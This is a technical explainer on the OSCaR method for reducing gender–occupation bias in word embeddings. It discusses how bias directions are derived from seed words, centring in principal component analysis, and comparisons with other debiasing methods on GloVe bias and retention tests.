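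The map is continuous because neighbouring wedges give the same result along the line where they meet. Two words with nearly identical vectors therefore aren't pulled apart just because a boundary lies between them. Hard debiasing doesn't guarantee this, since it can project one word and leave a near-synonym unchanged if only the second is on the protected list.

OSCaR also preserves the length of every word vector, because it only rotates each word within the plane. Dev and colleagues write in their introduction that embeddings "are stretched in a graded manner", which could suggest that some vectors grow, but only the angles between vectors are stretched.

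OSCaR changes the angles between words, and making gender and occupation less similar to each other makes some other pairs more similar. Two words at 10° and 50° from v1 move to 15° and 75°, so the gap between them widens from 40° to 60°. Two words at 90° and 150° move to 112.5° and 157.5°, so their gap narrows from 60° to 45°.

OSCaR is not a linear map. A map f is linear if it preserves sums and multiples, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for any two vectors. In the example, v1 + v2 has length 1.73, and OSCaR turns it without changing its length. But turning v1 and v2 separately and then adding them gives v1 + v2', which has length 1.41. No linear map could make v1 and v2 orthogonal while keeping all lengths the same, because a linear map that preserves all lengths also preserves all angles, so it could not widen the 60° between v1 and v2 to 90°. A linear map can hold v1 still and send v2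 to v2', but it would lengthen some vectors and shorten others. For instance, it would lengthen v2' from 1 to 1.29.

A gender direction is a difference between word vectors. OSCaR moves each word vector separately, and because this operation is nonlinear, the direction from the new "she" to the new "he" may differ from the old direction v1. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a successor to OSCaR that centres the vectors first and repeats the rotation.

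One can also undo the operation exactly. No two words with different vectors end up at the same point, so anyone who knows v1 and v2 can calculate where each word came from. If its new angle ψ is below 90°, its old angle was ψ × θ'/90°. Otherwise, the old angle was

180° − (180° − ψ) × (180° − θ')/90°

For the two words that ended up at 45° and 135°, this gives back the original 30° and 120°. Projection can't be undone this way, because it moves words that differed only in gender to the same point. OSCaR doesn't destroy the information about gender, but whether that recoverable information can still carry bias is a separate question.

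### Why "matriarch" needs no protection

Under the rotation formula, how far a word turns depends only on its position, so OSCaR doesn't need a list of protected words. Suppose that "matriarch" lies at 170° in the example, close to the female end of the gender line at 180°, and "patriarch" lies at 10°. "Matriarch" turns by only 2.5° and "patriarch" by 5°. This leaves them 157.5° apart, compared with 160° before, and moves "matriarch" slightly closer to the female end. An occupation word at 60° turns by the full 30°.

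This works if words with a definitional gender lie near the gender line and words with a stereotypical one lie near the occupation line, but many words lie near neither. "Chairman" combines a gender with a position of authority. If it lay at the same angle as "engineer", OSCaR would turn both words by the same amount, because the formula depends on angles and not on meaning. It would therefore weaken a definitional association and a stereotypical one equally.

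Aboagye and colleagues point out that OSCaR changes most words very little because it affects only two of 300 dimensions. As a rough check, if a vector of length 1 spread its length evenly over 300 dimensions, the part in those two dimensions would have a length of √(2/300), or about 0.08. Turning that part by as much as 30° would move the word by only about 0.04. Words that correlate strongly with gender or occupation have more of their length in those two dimensions and can move further, as intended.

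### "Almost everywhere differentiable"

Dev and colleagues also designed the operation so that it could be part of a language model during training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number would raise or lower the model's error. If a debiasing step sits between the word vectors and the rest of the model, training has to calculate gradients through it, so the step must be differentiable. This means that a tiny change in its input produces a predictable, proportional change in its output.

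OSCaR meets this condition except along the boundaries between wedges. In the example, moving a word by 1° moves its new position by 1.5° just before v2 and by 0.75° just after it, so there is no single correct rate at v2 itself. The same happens at v1 and in the two opposite directions. A vector with no component in the plane is also an exception, because it has no angle. Together, these exceptions take up no volume in the space, which is what "almost everywhere" means, and a word is very unlikely to land on one exactly. If a word does, the software can use the rate from one side. Dev compares this to hinge loss, a common measure of error that has a similar corner and causes no trouble in practice.

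Differentiability matters most for context-dependent models like BERT and RoBERTa. Their first layer is a table with one vector per word or word fragment, regardless of context, and OSCaR can operate on that table. Fine-tuning, which trains such a model further for a particular task, normally changes the table too and could gradually restore the association that OSCaR removed. Because OSCaR is differentiable, it can stay in place throughout fine-tuning and correct the vectors after every update. In Dev's experiments with BERT, projection reduced bias when it was active in both fine-tuning and testing but not when it was active only in testing, which is some evidence that this approach helps.

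OSCaR has an advantage in differentiability over hard debiasing and INLP, which treat words differently according to lists and have no clearly defined gradient. It has no such advantage over linear projection, which is differentiable everywhere. The dissertation therefore describes keeping projection and OSCaR active during fine-tuning and applying the other two methods only once.

In the published experiments, Dev and colleagues debiased RoBERTa's first layer before fine-tuning, then let the training change it freely. They did this for every method because they considered it fairer to the methods without gradients and closer to ordinary practice. They also tried freezing the first layer, but the scores varied too much between runs. The published RoBERTa results therefore don't show what OSCaR would achieve as a permanent part of a model, even though it was made differentiable for that purpose.

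### Which direction stays fixed

The paper contradicts itself about which concept is v1. In its method section, v1 is gender, which stays fixed, and v2 is occupation, which rotates. Its experiments section reverses these roles, making the occupation direction v1 and the he–she direction v2, so occupation stays fixed and gender rotates. The same contradiction appears in the dissertation and the final EMNLP version.

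The choice changes where every word ends up. With the same 60° between the directions, and all angles measured from the original gender direction, the two versions give these results:

| | Before | After, gender fixed | After, occupation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | 0° | 0° | −30° |
| Word A | 30° | 45° | 15° |
| Occupation direction | 60° | 90° | 60° |
| Word B | 120° | 135° | 105° |

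With occupation fixed, word A turns towards the original gender direction instead of away from it. But in every row the last two columns differ by exactly 30°, and this is no accident of the example. For a word at an angle α between the two directions, fixing gender gives a new angle of 90° × α/θ'. Fixing occupation gives

θ' − (θ' − α) × 90°/θ' = 90° × α/θ' − θ

The difference is θ in all four wedges, so one version is the other with the whole plane rotated by θ. This rotation doesn't change any lengths or any angles between words.

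The contradiction therefore doesn't affect tests that only compare words with each other. WEAT and WEAT* use only cosines between word vectors, so OSCaR's scores on them would be identical either way. It should also make little difference to an inference model trained from scratch on the modified GloVe vectors, since the model can learn to use either orientation equally well.

The two versions can affect RoBERTa differently because its later layers were trained on the original vectors and don't rotate with the plane. One version leaves "he" and "she" roughly in place and moves occupation words, while the other moves the pronouns. Fine-tuning may compensate for some of this difference, but anyone reproducing the RoBERTa results needs to know which version produced them. The experiments section is probably the better guide, since it describes what the researchers ran.

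### Watching the rotation in VERB

OSCaR changes word vectors only within a plane, so a flat screen can show the whole operation. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source program that animates OSCaR and three other debiasing methods. The program comes with GloVe vectors for 100,000 words and transforms all of them, while users pick a few to watch.

In their illustration of OSCaR, gender is the fixed direction, as in the method section of the OSCaR paper. The display goes through four views:

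1. The starting view shows the chosen words from the perspective in which they vary most. The gender and occupation directions are visibly correlated, with "maid" towards the female side and "engineer" towards the male side.
2. The program turns the viewpoint, without changing the data, until the screen coincides with the plane of the two directions and gender runs along the horizontal axis.
3. The words move as OSCaR rotates them, and the occupation direction comes to stand at right angles to gender.
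4. The program again looks for the perspective with the most variation, this time in the modified data. The two directions still appear orthogonal, and the stereotypical pattern among the occupations is no longer apparent.

OSCaR also moves "programmer", "grandpa" and "grandma", although none of them helped define either direction. "Programmer" stays near the other technical occupations, and "grandpa" and "grandma" keep their difference in gender.

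The illustration explains the operation well but is weaker as evidence that it works. The researchers chose the displayed words, and the third view shows only two dimensions out of at least 50, so words that look close on the screen may be far apart in the full embedding. Rathore and colleagues caution that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as a whole but doesn't remove every way of finding an association between words aligned with them.

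The illustration also uses different seed words from the OSCaR paper. It derives the gender direction from eight words instead of two, and the occupation direction from "engineer", "scientist", "lawyer", "banker", "nurse", "homemaker", "maid" and "receptionist", only four of which are among the paper's ten. Different seed words give different directions, so the plane on the screen differs from the one in which Dev and colleagues rotated their vectors.

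## How the gender and occupation directions are chosen

OSCaR puts two directions at right angles whatever they represent. If the occupation direction captures something other than occupation, putting it at right angles to the gender direction does little to reduce bias. The seed words and the technique that turns them into a direction therefore matter as much as the rotation. For gender, Dev and colleagues subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". For occupation, they take the first principal component of the vectors for ten job titles.

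### Four ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a gender direction is to subtract one word's vector from another's. "He" and "she" suit this method because both are very common and differ in little besides gender. The same pair also works in BERT and RoBERTa because, as Dev notes, these models store "he" and "she" whole, while they split many rarer words into fragments.

A single pair passes on whatever is peculiar to its two words, and averaging over more words reduces this. Given a list of male words and a list of female words, one can subtract the average vectors:

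v = (mean of male words − mean of female words) / length of this difference

Dev did this with ten male names, including "john" and "william", and ten female names, including "mary" and "sarah". The words in the two lists don't have to be paired, which helps with names because "john" has no particular female counterpart.

When the words do come in pairs, one can compute the difference within each pair and look for the direction that these differences share. This is where principal components come in. For the differences d1, d2, …, dn, the first principal component is the direction u of length 1 that makes

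(d1 · u)² + (d2 · u)² + … + (dn · u)²

as large as possible. Each term measures how far one difference extends along u. Hard debiasing finds its gender direction from ten pairs in this way.

The same calculation also works on the words themselves instead of their differences. OSCaR uses this version for occupation because words like "banker" have no opposites, which the other techniques need.

| Technique | Seed words | Example |
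|---|---|---|
| Difference of one pair | Two opposites | OSCaR's gender direction |
| Difference of two means | Two opposite lists, not paired | Dev's direction from names |
| First component of pair differences | Matched pairs | Hard debiasing |
| First component of one list | One list, no opposites | OSCaR's occupation direction |

### Whether to subtract the mean

The formula for u measures everything from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. Standard principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average of the vectors, a step called centring. The first component of a word list mostly reflects what the words have in common if the vectors aren't centred, and the main way the words differ if they are. For a list of occupations these are different concepts, and Dev and colleagues don't specify which one they used.

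A constructed example shows how much the choice of directions matters. Each word has two numbers, one for gender (positive for male) and one for how strongly the word relates to work. Two female-leaning jobs lie at (−1, 3) and two male-leaning jobs at (1, 3).

Without centring, the direction (0, 1) scores 4 × 3² = 36 and the direction (1, 0) scores 4 × 1² = 4, so the first component is (0, 1), which represents only occupation. It is already orthogonal to the gender direction, so OSCaR would change nothing, even though every job in the list leans clearly toward one gender.

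Centring first subtracts the average, (0, 3), which leaves two jobs at (−1, 0) and two at (1, 0). This removes what the jobs have in common, so the first principal component is (1, 0), the gender direction. The occupation and gender directions are then the same, so they don't define a plane to rotate in and OSCaR can't run.

The balance of the list also matters. With three jobs at (−1, 3) and one at (1, 3), the centred component is still gender, but the uncentred one is now (−0.18, 0.98), which tilts about 10° towards the female side. OSCaR would cancel the tilt by turning the occupation side of the plane 10° the other way. The gender component would change from −1 to −0.51 for the three female-leaning jobs and from 1 to 1.37 for the male-leaning job. The average lean of the four jobs almost disappears, but the gap between the two kinds of job only narrows from 2 to 1.88. An uncentred direction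 could therefore leave most of the gender difference between "nurse" and "doctor" in place.

OSCaR has to turn a centred direction much further. Suppose the male-leaning jobs also have slightly more job-ness, so two jobs lie at (−1, 2.7) and two at (1, 3.3). The centred component is then 17° from gender, and OSCaR has to turn it by 73°. This narrows the gap between the two pairs of jobs from 2 to about 0.5. It also leaves all four jobs leaning female by roughly 2 units, because the rotation turns their shared job-ness along with their differences.

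Centring pair differences is a mistake. Let man − woman be (2, 0.5) and king − queen be (2, −0.5), where the first number is again gender. Without centring, the principal component is (1, 0), which is the gender direction. Centring subtracts the average of the two differences, (2, 0), and leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which contain no gender.

The written description of hard debiasing can lead to this mistake. The developers of Responsibly, a toolkit for detecting bias, noted in a code comment that the 2016 paper and its program disagree. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that they computed the principal components of ten difference vectors. The corresponding function in Responsibly instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both words, which gives two equal and opposite vectors, ±(a − b)/2. These average to zero, so centring does not change them. Someone who followed the written description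 with ordinary PCA software could accidentally subtract the gender direction.

The written evidence is mixed on whether OSCaR's occupation direction was computed with centring. In an earlier chapter of the dissertation, Dev computed a gender direction without centring and contrasted this with the centred PCA used in hard debiasing. Dev may have done the same for the occupation direction.

There are more signs of centring, though. Aboagye and colleagues, who include Phillips, give "high-to-low power occupations" as an example of OSCaR's second direction, and centring produces this kind of contrast between jobs. They also tried a variant of their own method for single lists that looks for the point where two principal-component lines come closest. Uncentred lines all meet at the origin, so the search makes sense only for centred ones.

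OSCaR's effect also suggests that centring is the more likely reading. Five of the ten seed jobs are stereotypically female (nurse, secretary, maid, dancer, cleaner) and five are stereotypically male, so an uncentred component would probably be close to orthogonal to gender already. OSCaR would then have had little to correct, yet it lowers GloVe's bias scores considerably. For anyone who wants to reproduce the results, it is safer to take this step from the released code than from the description.

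### The ten occupations

If Dev and colleagues centred the vectors, the first component represents the largest contrast among these ten words. That could be gender, pay and status, or the difference between performers (such as "dancer" and "player") and everyone else. One unusual vector can strongly influence a component computed from ten words.

Several of the ten words are also ambiguous. The vector for "cleaner" combines the job with the comparative of "clean", and the one for "advocate" combines the noun with the verb. A "player" may be an athlete or a device that plays music, and a "secretary" may be an office worker or the head of a government department. Aboagye and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may work less well when a list is too short or its words have several meanings, and both are true of this list.

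Dev and colleagues didn't explain why they chose these ten seed words. They wanted to keep the seed words separate from the test words, so that OSCaR couldn't do well just by fixing the seed words. In the dissertation, Dev describes the seed list as disjoint from the occupations in the tests. This is true of the inference test, because Dev removed the ten seed words from its list of occupations for the OSCaR experiments, but not of WEAT, where "nurse" is both a seed word and one of the six occupations tested. That one word probably doesn't explain OSCaR's good score.

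Antoniak and Mimno's warning about unchecked word lists also applies to OSCaR's seed words. In *Bad Seeds* (2021), they found that researchers often reuse lists made for one purpose in studies with a different purpose. A poor list gives a wrong score when used in a bias test, but in OSCaR it moves the whole vocabulary in the wrong plane.

### How much the directions depend on the seed words

One way to test a word list is to recompute the direction from different words and compare the results. Dev reports four such comparisons in GloVe. For gender, Dev compares he − she with directions from other gendered words. For religion and nationality, Dev compares the first component of eight words with that of the full list they came from.

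| Concept | Directions compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | he − she, and the names | 0.80 | 37° |
| Gender | he − she, and gendered pairs | 0.76 | 41° |
| Religion | 8 words, and all 25 | 0.72 | 44° |
| Nationality | 8 words, and all 40 | 0.56 | 56° |

All four cosines are far above chance, since two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. The gender directions clearly have much in common, but they are still 37° to 41° apart, which is a lot for a method meant to correct an angle.

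Because its cosine with he − she is 0.80, the names direction has a part of length 0.8 along he − she and a part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Projecting out he − she leaves the second part unchanged. OSCaR has a similar limit because it makes the occupation direction orthogonal to only one estimate of gender. An occupation direction that is exactly orthogonal to he − she can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with the names direction.

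The figures for religion and nationality are more relevant to occupation, because they come from the same technique and from lists of similar length. They may somewhat overstate how stable the directions are, because each full list includes the eight words it is compared with, which makes the two directions more similar. The overlap is larger for religion (8 of 25) than for nationality (8 of 40), which may explain some of the difference between their results. The dissertation has no such comparison for the ten occupations. If their direction were as unstable as the one for nationality, a longer list of jobs could give a direction more than 50° away.

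Aboagye and colleagues abandoned single lists for this reason. They found the resulting directions "not as stable" as differences between means, although they give no figures. On gendered words, separating the male words from the female ones gave them a direction closer to the intended one than running PCA on a single list. They also got less reliable results when they pooled two opposite lists and took the first component, or used the direction of a trained linear classifier. Rathore and colleagues describe the differences between techniques based on PCA, clustering and classification as surprising.

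They defined every concept by two opposite word lists and subtracted one list's mean vector from the other's. Gender has two obvious opposites in most word lists, but occupation doesn't, so they used contrasts such as career versus family and science versus art. They also ran OSCaR on directions of this kind, so their OSCaR results are for the rotation with better seed words, not the version with he − she and ten job titles.

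### Whether one gender direction is enough

OSCaR uses a single direction for each concept. For gender, Dev has some evidence that one is enough. Dev took the differences between the words in ten gendered pairs, which together span ten dimensions, then projected 100,000 word vectors from a Wikipedia embedding into this space and measured how strongly they spread along each principal direction. The first direction was almost twice as strong as the second, and the rest declined gradually. The drop from first to second was smaller when each pair contained one gendered word and one random word, and there was no significant drop with pairs of random words.

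Religion is harder to represent with a single direction than gender is. In GloVe, the second principal direction for religion is 71% as strong as the first, compared with 57% for gender. Dev used two directions to represent religion, but OSCaR as published would have to discard one of them.

More recent evidence suggests that even for gender, one direction captures some kinds of bias and misses others. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) computed the principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs and removed them from GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText embeddings. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first component brought "direct bias", the average size of the gender component in neutral words, close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing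 later components had almost no further effect on it.

That result may be less informative than it looks. Kresin and colleagues don't specify how they chose the gender direction for calculating direct bias. If it was the first component, removing that component makes direct bias zero by definition, and removing any other component can't change it, because principal components are orthogonal. The 48% is also hard to interpret, because they assume that the pair differences average to zero. Differences that all run from a female word to a male one can't average to zero unless someone subtracts the mean, which would remove much of the gender direction. Their formula uses the original differences, so they probably didn't subtract the mean.

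Kresin and colleagues' WEAT result doesn't have this problem. As they removed more components, WEAT scores fell more slowly than direct bias and sometimes rose again, and no single component had a large effect. The associations that WEAT measures are apparently spread over many directions. Removing more directions also made words lose more of their original nearest neighbours.

Kresin and colleagues tested projection rather than OSCaR, which also changes a second direction. But OSCaR represents gender by a single pair of pronouns, which is narrower than the component they removed. Links between gender and occupation in other directions, such as those between first names and jobs, may lie partly outside OSCaR's plane.

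### Names as seed words

First names are an obvious alternative to pronouns, because they contain gender information that explicit pairs don't capture. To demonstrate this, Dev took the text of Wikipedia and replaced each word from 75 gendered pairs, such as "king" and "queen", with its partner half the time before training an embedding on it. Dev then applied the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which ranks a long list of occupations by their closeness to an average male vector and again by their closeness to an average female vector, then correlates the two rankings. A score of 1 means the order is the same for both genders. The swapping raised the score from 0.798 to 0.983 when the averages came from gendered pairs, but lowered it from 0.832 to 0.714 when they came from names.

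Dev also compared projection along a direction from gendered pairs with projection along a direction from names:

| Direction removed | ECT with gendered pairs | ECT with names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| From gendered pairs | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| From names | 0.943 | 0.999 |

Each direction scores best on the test that uses the same kind of word as its seeds. The 0.999 is nearly automatic, because removing the difference between two averages makes them equal. The scores of 0.935 and 0.943 are more informative because the test words differ in kind from the seed words. They show that either kind of seed reduces bias measured with the other kind, but not completely.

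Dev and colleagues then tried names as seeds for OSCaR, and their supplementary results look excellent at first. They computed the gender direction from common names, kept the same ten occupations, and measured WEAT*, on which a high score means that definitional gender has survived. The columns show which words represent gender in the test:

| | he, she | Gendered words | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
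| GloVe, unchanged | 1.845 | 1.856 | 1.874 |
| Projection, names as seeds | 1.778 | 1.705 | 1.701 |
| OSCaR, names as seeds | 1.847 | 1.857 | 1.875 |

With the names direction, OSCaR's scores are higher and within 0.002 of the unchanged embedding's. Dev reads the higher scores as evidence of OSCaR's precision, but a method that did nothing would also match the unchanged embedding. Bias scores would distinguish the two explanations, but Dev and colleagues report none for this version. With he − she as the gender direction, OSCaR scored between 1.361 and 1.543 on the same three tests, so it was clearly changing the embedding. The simplest explanation for the near-perfect scores is that the names direction was already almost orthogonal to the occupation direction, so the rotation barely changed the embedding.

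If so, the experiment is better evidence about seed words than about retention. The he − she and names directions have a cosine similarity of 0.80, and Dev treats both as good representations of gender. Yet replacing one with the other may reduce OSCaR's effect from marked to hardly any. Projection is less sensitive to the choice of direction. In Dev's tests on the Wikipedia embedding, it lowered a WEAT score from 1.623 to 1.233 with gendered pairs and to 1.219 with names.

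### Concepts that seed words capture poorly

Names can also define directions for concepts that have no natural word pairs. Dev computed directions from European American and African American names, from European American and Hispanic names, and, for age, from names popular in different periods. Dev used half of the names in each group to define the direction and the other half to test how strongly the groups differed in their association with positive and negative words. Projection lowered the WEAT score from 1.803 to 0.425 for African American names and from 1.461 to 0.480 for Hispanic names, but only from 0.915 to 0.704 for age.

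The same experiments show that names suggest ethnicity and age as well as gender, so a gender direction computed from names can pick up these differences unless the male and female lists match in both respects. Rare names are also a problem, because they appear too seldom in the training text for the embedding to place them well. Dev had to choose Hispanic names partly by how often they occur in Wikipedia.

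OSCaR also requires its user to name both concepts in advance, because it targets the link between gender and one other concept. Projection needs only a gender direction and weakens the link between gender and everything else. In the Wikipedia embedding, Dev found the analogy "he is to she as strong is to weak". Making gender orthogonal to occupation isn't designed to correct that association. To correct it with OSCaR, someone would have to notice it, choose seed words for strength and run the method again.

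For some concepts, researchers have not yet found suitable lists of seed words. Aboagye and colleagues give non-binary gender as an example. "They", the most common non-binary pronoun, is mostly used as a plural, so its single GloVe vector mainly reflects the plural meaning.

Another difficulty is that a direction has only two ends. Dev's general definition of projection allows sets of three words, such as "latina", "latino" and "latinx", but the experiments use only pairs. Aboagye and colleagues suggest contrasting words that reliably represent a group with a list of words for everyone else, instead of contrasting male and female words, and making the resulting direction orthogonal to the concept in question. They haven't tested this, and it still depends on finding suitable words.

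## What OSCaR removes and keeps in GloVe embeddings

In 2021, Dev and colleagues compared OSCaR with linear projection (LP), hard debiasing (HD) and INLP on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. All four methods started from the he − she direction, and OSCaR also used the direction from the ten occupations. Dev and colleagues also introduced the two retention tests, WEAT* and SIRT. Most language software has since moved to context-dependent models, so the comparison is now mainly useful for understanding how the methods differ.

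### How much bias each method removed

Dev and colleagues ran WEAT on occupations, work versus home, and maths versus art. They also used the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which compares how occupations rank by closeness to male and to female words. Finally, they ran the inference test with sentences like the one about the driver. Scores near zero are better on WEAT, and higher scores are better on the other measures.

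| | WEAT, occupations | WEAT, work–home | WEAT, maths–art | ECT | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unchanged | 1.768 | 0.535 | 0.788 | 0.778 | 32.1% | 29.6% |
| LP | 0.618 | 0.168 | 0.282 | 0.982 | 38.2% | 39.7% |
| HD | 0.241 | 0.157 | 0.273 | 0.942 | 34.7% | 32.7% |
| INLP | 0.495 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.844 | 49.9% | 53.9% |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 0.170 | 0.307 | 0.980 | 40.0% | 41.4% |

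OSCaR has the lowest score on occupations, practically level with HD. On the other two WEAT tests it has the highest score of the four methods, although LP is only slightly better. This pattern makes sense for a method that targets occupation. OSCaR's reduction of more than 60% in those two scores is more surprising, and suggests that it affects more than the single association it targets. The occupation direction probably overlaps with the subjects of both tests, because "scientist" is one of OSCaR's seed words and words for work and home are obviously connected with jobs.

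Random word sets gave WEAT scores with a standard deviation of 0.33, so the drop from 1.768 on occupations is far too large to be chance. But the work–home score was only 1.6 standard deviations from zero before debiasing, so there was little measurable bias to remove. The methods differ by at most 0.053 on that test, which is almost no evidence about which is best.

A WEAT score of zero doesn't mean that every word is neutral either, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves. Suppose "doctor" and "nurse" lean towards "he" by 0.2, while "lawyer" and "secretary" lean towards "she" by 0.2. The male-stereotyped words (doctor and lawyer) then average zero, as do the female-stereotyped words (nurse and secretary), so the WEAT score is zero.

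WEAT also misses a gender bias that all occupations share, because it compares one group of jobs with another. ECT misses it too, because it compares only how the jobs rank. OSCaR rotates occupation words together, so it could move the whole group towards one gender without either test detecting it.

The inference test can detect a shared lean, because "neutral" is the right answer for each sentence pair on its own. INLP did best on this test, with a Net Neutral of 49.9% against OSCaR's 40.0%. OSCaR's lead over LP is only 1.8 points, less than the average effect of deleting a random direction in the 2019 experiments, so it could easily be noise. Even after OSCaR, the model predicted entailment or contradiction for almost 59% of the pairs.

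Some of those wrong answers may not be biased. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) notes that Fraction Neutral can't distinguish bias from ordinary mistakes. A model that answers "contradiction" for both the man and the woman is wrong twice but hasn't favoured either gender. The 2023 paper therefore proposes counting entailment as biased when the hypothesis fits a stereotype, and contradiction as biased when it goes against one. The GloVe comparison doesn't separate biased answers from ordinary mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from fewer ordinary mistakes.

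The two kinds of test disagree most clearly on HD, which almost matched OSCaR on the occupation WEAT but improved Net Neutral the least. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports more generally that measures of an embedding's geometry, including WEAT, don't reliably predict bias in the software that uses the embedding. The inference results are probably the better guide for choosing a method for a real application, though they come from only one task.

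### WEAT*: does definitional gender survive in the vectors?

WEAT* uses the same formula as WEAT, but with words that should differ in gender, so a high score is good. It measures how strongly seven male words (man, male, boy, brother, him, his, son) and their seven female counterparts are associated with gender. Dev and colleagues represented gender in three ways: by "he" and "she", by 59 definitionally gendered words for each gender (such as "father" and "mother"), and by 700 first names for each gender.

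| Gender represented by | GloVe, unchanged | LP | HD | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 1.845 | 0.385 | 1.667 | 0.789 | 1.361 |
| Gendered words | 1.856 | 1.207 | 1.554 | 1.368 | 1.396 |
| Names | 1.874 | 1.389 | 0.822 | 0.873 | 1.543 |

(In the dissertation, Dev prints "brother" in the female list too. This must be a misprint for "sister", because a word that appeared in both lists would limit the score to 2 × √(12/14), or about 1.85, and two of the scores for unchanged GloVe are higher.)

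OSCaR keeps the most gender information in names and comes second to HD on the other two tests. Its lead over INLP on gendered words is only 0.028, too small to mean much.

LP's very poor score of 0.385 for "he" and "she" is probably meaningless. LP removes the direction he − she, which is the entire difference between the two vectors, so they become identical. Every other word is then equally close to both, and the WEAT* formula divides zero by zero. In practice, tiny rounding errors replace the zeros, and dividing them gives an arbitrary number. Dev also suspects the score is random.

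The same problem might affect LP's ordinary WEAT scores. Dev describes the gender words for those tests as the lists of seven in one place and as the he–she vector in another. If the tests used only "he" and "she", LP's 0.618 on occupations would be just as meaningless, and so would OSCaR's apparent advantage over LP there.

Like WEAT, WEAT* is also insensitive to the size of the similarities, so a high score doesn't mean that most of the gender information remains. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that in the extreme case, when each target set contains a single word, the score is always 2 or −2, however small the similarities are.

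### Why hard debiasing keeps "mother" but loses "Sophia"

HD has the best scores for "he" and "she" and for gendered words, but the worst for names. It even does worse on names than LP, which protects no words at all. The reason is the equalising step, which makes pairs like "man" and "woman" differ only along the gender direction v:

man = μ + zv

woman = μ − zv

Here μ is the part that the two vectors share and z is a number. A name such as "Sophia" is not on the protected list, so HD projects it and its vector n has no component along v. It follows that

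⟨n, man⟩ = ⟨n, μ⟩ = ⟨n, woman⟩

HD makes "Sophia" exactly as close to "man" as to "woman", just as it was designed to do with "babysit". LP doesn't equalise, so "man" and "woman" still differ in other directions, and some of those differences match the ones between male and female names. If HD had equalised all seven test pairs, no gender signal would be left in its score on names. It reached 0.822, probably because its lists contained only some of the pairs, including brother–sister and son–daughter.

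Aboagye and colleagues later got the opposite result for HD and names, again because of HD's list. They introduced a retention test called SWEAT, which randomly splits a list of male words and a list of female words into halves. It then uses WEAT to check whether each half is still closer to the other half of its own list than to words of the other gender, and averages the result over ten splits. When they used names to define the gender direction, HD left those names unprojected, and their SWEAT score barely changed, from 1.904 to 1.912. The score was 1.855 after OSCaR, 1.089 after LP and 0.948 after INLP.

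HD preserves gender well in the words it is told to preserve, but poorly in others. OSCaR depends less on which words are chosen. The SWEAT score on gendered words was 1.767 before debiasing, and fell to 1.587 with OSCaR, 1.196 with HD and 0.553 with INLP. These experiments paired gender with pleasant and unpleasant words instead of occupations and used different seed words, so they are some evidence that OSCaR's retention doesn't depend on the choices made in 2021. However, gendered words in the same lists were only weakly associated with pleasantness before debiasing, so OSCaR probably had little to change.

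### SIRT: does definitional gender survive in inferences?

The sentence inference retention test (SIRT) uses the same kind of sentences as the bias test, but its premises specify a gender. For example, "The lady bought a bagel" entails "The woman bought a bagel" and contradicts "The man bought a bagel". The contradiction assumes that both sentences describe the same purchase, as is usual in SNLI. A model that always answers "neutral" fails this test completely.

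For the entailment half, Dev and colleagues combined twelve gendered words in the premise with "man", "male", "woman" or "female" in the hypothesis. They used only these general words in the hypothesis because a specific word such as "mother" entails "woman", but not the reverse. The contradiction half uses sixteen words without this restriction, since any male word contradicts any female one. Both halves draw on the 27 verbs and 184 objects of the bias test, and each has about 47,000 pairs. The dissertation gives over 400,000 for each, but that can't be right for entailment, where these words, verbs and objects allow at most 12 × 2 × 27 × 184 = 119,232 pairs.

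The net and fraction scores work as in the bias test, with the correct answer in place of "neutral":

| | GloVe, unchanged | LP | HD | INLP | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Entail | 89.5% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 74.8% | 84.5% |
| Fraction Entail | 96.7% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Net Contradict | 84.0% | 71.5% | 54.4% | 62.4% | 74.7% |
| Fraction Contradict | 88.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 75.9% |

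OSCaR scores best of the four methods in every row, and its Net Entail score is 84.5, compared with the original 89.5. But on contradiction, the model gets about one pair in four wrong, up from one in nine.

HD comes last on both net scores but second on both fraction scores, and on contradiction it is within a point of OSCaR. With HD, the model usually picked the right answer but was much less confident, so the low net scores don't necessarily mean that HD removed the most gender information.

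HD's model was also worse at inference in general. On the ordinary SNLI test, its F1 score, which combines how often the model's labels are right with how many cases of each label it finds, fell from 87.3 to 83.3. The other methods lost less: LP scored 87.1, OSCaR 86.9 and INLP 85.9. One possible cause unrelated to gender is rescaling. The original version of HD rescales vectors to length 1, which Dev and Phillips advised against in 2019 because a vector's length contains useful information. If the 2021 version did the same, this could explain part of both the lower accuracy and the lower confidence.

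### What each method pays for its reduction in bias

A shift towards "neutral" raises the score on the bias test and lowers it on SIRT, so the two scores need to be read together. A crude but useful baseline is to skip debiasing and make the unchanged GloVe model answer "neutral", with complete confidence, to a random share of all questions. Answering 11.6% of them this way would raise Net Neutral from 32.1% to 40.0%, the same as OSCaR, but would lower Net Entail by 11.6% of 89.5, or 10.4 points. Any method worth using should lower Net Entail by less than this for the same gain in Net Neutral.

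| | Gain in Net Neutral | Loss in Net Entail | Baseline loss | Loss in Net Contradict | Baseline loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 6.1 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| HD | 2.6 | 22.7 | 3.4 | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| INLP | 17.8 | 14.7 | 23.5 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
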